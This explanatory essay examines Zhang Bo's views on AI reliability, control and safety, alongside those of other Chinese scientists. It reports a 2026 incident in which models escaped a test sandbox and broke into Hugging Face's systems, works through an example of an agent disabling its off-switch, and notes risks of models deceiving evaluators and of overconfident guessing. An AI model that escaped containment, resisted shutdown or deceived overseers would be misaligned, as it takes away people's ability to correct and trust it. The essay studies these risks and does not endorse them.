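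The claim that errors are inevitable is safe but weak, because people make errors too. It matters more how often a system errs and whether anything catches the mistake. In programming, both have improved greatly. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, said at AGI-Next that in 2021 users often had to generate ten programs to get one that ran. By 2026, he said, models could often complete complex programming tasks at the first attempt. Tang sells such models, but they have clearly improved. A chatbot with web access can also look up facts such as the words of a song, though it may still pick an unreliable source or misread a good one.

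Dependence on the prompt is only partly a defect, because a different question should get a different answer. It is a problem when two wordings of the same question get conflicting answers, or when a hostile user finds wording that defeats a safeguard. Rando and colleagues' work on attacks suggests that the second problem remains serious. According to Wallstreetcn, Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, told the summit that businesses fear uncontrollable error most, more than slowness.

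Zhang has softened his claim that models don't know when they are wrong. In January 2026 he said researchers had observed some self-reflection in language models. He still objected that this reflection rests on "feelings", and that nobody can trace it or turn it into an accurate signal.

What he wants is usually called calibration. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it expresses 90% confidence. If only 60 of 100 such answers are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Users can tolerate a fairly high error rate if the doubtful answers come with a warning, because they then know which ones to check.

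Scoring can encourage overconfidence. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and "I don't know" scores higher. Developers can change the scoring without adding symbols or adopting a new theory of meaning, so at least part of the defect need not be permanent.

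Programming errors can be corrected more directly. When code fails a test, the model receives the failure as new input and can try again, however confident it was at first. Tang said developers build this into training through reinforcement learning, in which a program or environment checks the result. He also said that mathematics and code have clear checks, but people must still judge whether a web page looks good, and that developers are running short of tasks a machine can verify. Zhang's 2023 criticism therefore applies more strongly to essays and medical advice than to code.

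### Progress without the golden key

Zhang's claim about the models' inner workings has only partly held up. Researchers can trace some of the internal steps behind particular answers, but they can't tell in general from a large model's weights when it will be wrong. This opacity is still a good reason for caution, especially where nobody can check the output.

But developers did not need a theory of how the network represents what it has learned in order to improve it. Tang attributes the gains since 2023 to more data and computing power, further training after the initial next-word stage, and automatic feedback on results. If Zhang meant that the "golden key" was necessary for making AI more capable, this progress counts against him, though the key may still be necessary for knowing when to trust a model.

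### From talking to acting

Zhang told the students in September 2026 that language models "can only talk, not do" and need to be able to act. For work on a computer, this was already out of date. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, had said in January that the company's Kimi K2 model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in one task, according to ChinaTalk. A tool call is a request to another program, for example to search the web or run code.

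An agent that had a 99% chance of success at each of 300 steps and could not recover from a failure would finish the task only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). An agent that regularly completes tasks of this length must either fail much less often or recover from its mistakes. Such agents therefore weaken two of Zhang's criticisms, that models cannot act and that they cannot correct themselves.

Zhang knew about these systems. At the summit he had said that AI was already a "functional-action subject", able to do useful things for people. In September he was answering a question about robots and world models (models that predict how a physical scene will change), so he probably meant physical action. He described two routes to it. One joins language, vision and action, and the other learns a world model from video and then adds language and action.

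The boundary Zhang drew in 2023 between language and other domains has also become less clear. He credited ChatGPT's success with language to next-word prediction. In February 2026 *Nature* published a paper from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that applies a similar method to images and video as well as text, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*.

Robots have further to go. Huang, the academy's chairman, said in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) that models joining vision, language and action can already handle specific jobs such as moving and gripping objects. He prefers world models for general-purpose robots, but said they were at an early stage. He expects robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years if researchers can give them physical common sense and control their energy use. Zhang gave the students no date. He warned them that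 investors' money tends to produce bubbles, and told them not to settle for building robots that turn somersaults for show.

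## What he says about AI risk and control

In 2020 Zhang worried more about chips implanted in the brain than about machines taking over. 看看新闻Knews, which interviewed him around that year's World AI Conference, summarised him as calling rule by robots an entirely distant concern. He worried that a chip meant to restore a patient's sight might also alter the patient's personality, and he left unintended harm of this kind to researchers' self-discipline. He wanted laws to deal with deliberate misuse, such as a chip that makes soldiers unafraid to die. He compared the choice of how to use the technology to the choice with nuclear energy, which can supply electricity or destroy humanity.

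He also called innovation and safety governance "equally important", arguing that AI companies would not develop healthily if their products had safety problems (Cheng, 2021, *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say*).

### The Wuzhen speech

Zhang gave a much sharper warning at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 10 November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT came out. He said people used to think they would lose control of machines only when machines approached or surpassed human intelligence. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Zhang and two other scientists, translates his next words as "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". China Daily (2022) gives a milder version, "we've started to lose control sooner than expected".

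Zhang said that programs could already write text and make pictures on request, but could also escape the user's control and produce biased or false information. Decisions based on that information could lead to disaster. A system under attack might even act destructively.

According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control", and authors generally use the term for any situation that falls short of control. Zhang trained in automatic control, where "control" has a fairly exact meaning. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it measures the temperature, has a heater with a known effect, and corrects any difference from the target. A neural network can be hard to control in this sense even if it isn't intelligent. If it is opaque, the people running it can observe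 its output but can't tell which adjustment will correct a fault without causing another. If it is fragile, a disturbance too small to notice can change the output completely.

On this reading, Zhang's claim was reasonable in 2022 but weaker than it sounds. Developers could not reliably steer their systems, but they could still switch them off. Being unable to steer a system is dangerous mainly when people use it widely or rely on it for something important. Even a rudimentary model that makes a serious error once in a million answers will make 100 such errors a day if it gives 100 million answers a day.

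### Misuse and accidents

Zhang divided the dangers by whether anyone intends the harm, much as he had with brain implants. In Logogram's account of the speech, he called deliberate misuse *lànyòng* (滥用) and accidents *wùyòng* (误用, literally "mistaken use"). He wanted compulsory governance against misuse, through law and public scrutiny. For accidents, he wanted rigorous evaluation, supervision throughout research, development and use, and remedies prepared in advance.

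Deliberate misuse and hidden faults need different remedies. A penalty can deter a fraudster, but it can't alert an engineer to a hidden fault. Testing may find the fault, but it won't stop fraud committed with a program that works properly, and improving a video generator makes its fakes more convincing.

Some cases fall under both headings. When someone fools a security camera with an adversarial example, the attacker intends harm, but the developer is responsible for the camera's weakness. A law against the attack would not remove the developer's duty to test the camera.

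At the time, Zhang dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons but regarded deepfake fraud as already a serious problem. He was right to take deepfakes seriously. Nearly four years later, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026) still described them as "becoming a major source of risk".

His view of weapons is now badly out of date. In April 2026 scientists from several countries met at the Royal Society in London and signed a statement on attacks that use AI. The text appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Zhang Ya-Qin's institute at Tsinghua, AIR (清华大学智能产业研究院). The signatories expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They also wrote that leading AI systems outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to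 designing pathogens. Biological misuse was developing more slowly, and as of mid-2025 models could help non-experts with only some steps of laboratory work. This doesn't make Zhang's ranking foolish for 2022, when language models could do far less, but it would be a poor guide to priorities now.

### Freedom for machines, and limits on them

Zhang has often said that intelligence and control are in tension. In Logogram's translation, he says that people who want intelligent machines cannot make them obey completely and must allow them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". China Daily reported a similar remark from the Wuzhen speech, but in its version the AI industry, not the machines, needs liberty and autonomy. If both come from the same remark, Logogram's version fits his argument better.

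A program with a fixed instruction for every situation can do only what its programmers foresaw. AlphaGo Zero became so strong at Go because it could choose moves that no person had recommended. If a human player had approved each move, that player's judgement would have limited the program.

Zhang has nevertheless warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines "should be restricted and regulated". He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). He wants countries to cooperate on standards that serve all of humanity and allow for different views of ethics.

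These statements are compatible with the Wuzhen speech, since superior intelligence may be enough to cause a loss of control without being the only possible cause. His calls for freedom and for restriction can also be partly reconciled if the machine chooses the means and people set the limits. For example, a delivery robot can choose its own route but be prevented from leaving the pavement or going faster than walking pace.

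A limit works only if the machine can't find a way round it. The robot's designers can list most of the ways it might leave the pavement, but they could not do the same for a system much better at planning than they are, which is the kind Zhang wants to restrict. He has not explained how the restrictions would hold, or how anyone would know when a machine began to need them.

Zhang's programme faces a further conflict, because he promises that third-generation AI will be both more capable and controllable. If intelligence requires freedom from control, better engineering cannot remove that conflict completely. Explainability would help, since a supervisor who can follow a machine's reasoning may be able to step in without dictating every action. But Zhang would still have to settle for overseeing a partly independent system.

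### Does the danger depend on consciousness?

If "subjective consciousness" means having experiences, it seems to be the wrong thing to fear. An agent might earn one point for finishing a task, which it does 90% of the time if left running. If there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it can disable the switch without losing points, its expected score rises to 0.9. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch, and the calculation involves no feelings or wish to live. A conscious machine would also threaten nobody if it had no goals and no means of acting.

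The agent's designers could subtract a point for touching the switch, which would change its choice. But they would have to think of this beforehand, and of every other action that has the same effect.

Logogram suggests a more charitable reading, in which Zhang uses "consciousness" to mean that an AI has coherent long-term goals, is aware of its own situation and can plan strategically. That would make his warning much stronger. It also fits his remark in January 2026 that AI was already a "functional-action subject", which suggests that he separates acting usefully from having an inner life. The word still matters for policy, because a regulator could wait indefinitely for evidence of consciousness but could start testing immediately for long-term planning and attempts to avoid shutdown.

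Zhang has also speculated that a language model would need "self-awareness" to be fully aligned with people. He considers this unnecessary, because machine intelligence need not resemble human intelligence. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes nearly the opposite view. At a forum in July 2026 he proposed giving models self-perception, empathy and the ability to take another's perspective, so that they could form their own moral judgements, according to China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026).

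### Are his views underdeveloped?

Logogram finds the three scientists broadly reasonable but thinks their views are sometimes "fuzzy or not fully thought-through" and have not been through much hard debate. It also mentions Zhang's commercial interest through RealAI.

Some of the vagueness may arise because most of his views reach readers as a few sentences from a speech, often in translation. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) explains that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), covers both human control over AI and the protection of AI systems from hackers. When Zhang calls for "safe" AI, he could mean either or both.

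A better defence is that his practical advice has aged well. By 2023 he wanted thorough evaluations and predictions built into the design of autonomous systems. Logogram compares this with California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, both of which require developers to set out which risks they will evaluate and how the results affect their safeguards. The European code also asks companies to predict when their systems will cross further risk thresholds. Such tests don't require a theory of consciousness. This defence covers what Zhang says about accidents but not superintelligence, on which he has offered little beyond a warning, so the criticism seems fair there.

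### The 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. China News Service identified the escaped models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said the incident was a sign that the most advanced models may carry unknown risks.

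The case supports Zhang's central point in Wuzhen. A developer lost control of its systems even though no one had built a superintelligence, and the agents need not have been conscious for this to happen. The models' opacity probably made matters worse, since OpenAI could not tell from their weights what they would do.

But these machines were hardly rudimentary, since the chatbots of 2022 could not have carried out such an attack. The break-in doesn't look like a case of fragility either. The agents did damage because they were good at pursuing a goal and the barriers around them were too weak. Zhang's warning about "subjective consciousness", as Logogram reads the phrase, fits this better than the reasons he gave in 2022.

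The case is also hard to classify under his distinction between misuse and accidents. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in, so it was an accident, but for Hugging Face it was an attack. The term "mistaken use" poorly describes harm that a machine causes by choosing its own methods.

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has a category that fits better. In Yicai's *专访张宏江* (2026), an interview prompted partly by the break-in, he distinguished between models that bad people exploit, models designed with malice, and models designed without malice that cause unexpected damage while carrying out a task. He fears the last kind most because they can devise their own behaviour without recognising the risk.

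Zhang Bo's advice fits this accident better than his explanation does. Evaluation alone was not enough, since the accident happened during an evaluation. Supervising the whole process might have caught the escape before the models reached Hugging Face, and a remedy prepared in advance might have limited the damage.

### Other Chinese scientists

Andrew Yao, who chaired THUAI's academic committee, shares Zhang's concern about missing theory. In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Jin (2025) reported Yao's view that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms and that AGI is arriving faster than expected. Yao is more explicit than Zhang about what could go wrong. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said in 2025, when he also called for attention to "existential risks". Both quotations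 appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which MIRI, an American research institute, compiled to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI. Yao's worry bears directly on Zhang's main remedy for accidents, because an agent that deceives its examiners can pass an evaluation it ought to fail.

In November 2023 Yao also signed an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety, according to Sixth Tone. Zhang Ya-Qin asked for 10%. He told a forum in Beijing in March 2024 that the risks were still manageable but would grow quickly as AI spread from information into physical and biological systems, Yicai reported.

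Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, began discussing superintelligence publicly before Zhang began discussing deepfakes. In 2015 he wrote, mostly hopefully, about a "superbrain" that might surpass people. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu et al., 2021), which Huang co-wrote, traced the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness". Zhang makes the first two complaints about deep learning. The third suggests that other Chinese researchers also use his vocabulary of consciousness, and Logogram finds the word as unclear in this paper as in Zhang's usage.

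Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later said that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Logogram notes that BAAI has nonetheless produced little safety research.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the meetings that produced the London statement. AIR's notice does not mention Zhang Bo, but it also does not list every signatory. Sixth Tone does not name him among the Chinese academics behind the call for funding. It is unclear whether he has signed any joint statement on AI safety.

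### Development first

In September 2026 a student at his old school asked Zhang how to balance AI governance with innovation. He replied that China must put development first. If China does not master AI, he said, the future world will be hard to govern, and only mastery will make governing AI possible.

张 reported the answer under a subheading that called development the top priority and governance the "safety floor" (安全底线). The phrase "safety floor" does not appear in Zhang's quoted words. Xinhua's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping using it two months earlier, in his July speech to the World AI Conference. The newspaper probably supplied the phrase, which makes Zhang's answer sound more balanced than his quoted words do.

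In 2021 he had called development and safety governance "equally important". He may have changed his mind, perhaps because competition with the United States had become fiercer, but a short answer to a school student is weak evidence of that. Others in China also argue for development on safety grounds. In Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), the scientist Gong Ke argued that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity. He added that people should not halt progress by demanding absolute safety, and that engineers should build ethical rules into their designs.

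Zhang's argument is strongest on expertise. A government whose scientists don't understand advanced models can't test them properly and has to rely on what foreign developers tell it. The signatories of the London statement also wanted leading AI countries to develop their own ability to test models for dangerous capabilities. A country with strong AI companies also has more say in negotiations over standards, so putting development first doesn't have to contradict Zhang's calls for cooperation.

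But the argument doesn't show that development must come before governance. Testing a model takes skill and access, but not necessarily the ability to build the world's best one. If every leading country used the same reasoning, each would wait until it was ahead before accepting limits, and they could not all be ahead. Zhang Hongjiang told Yicai that such zero-sum thinking is short-sighted. He doesn't expect any one country or company to restrain itself, so he wants international coordination and supervision now.

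China's authorities were asking for more than Zhang's answer implied. In July Xi called for measures against loss of control and for AI to always remain under human control. In September the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned that AI might improve itself beyond human control, and listed disobedience and deception among the risks, according to MIRI. The London signatories wrote that "preparing before capabilities emerge, rather than after" must be the default. That position is hard to reconcile with mastering AI first and governing it later. It is closer to Zhang's recommendation in Wuzhen that developers have remedies ready before anything went wrong.
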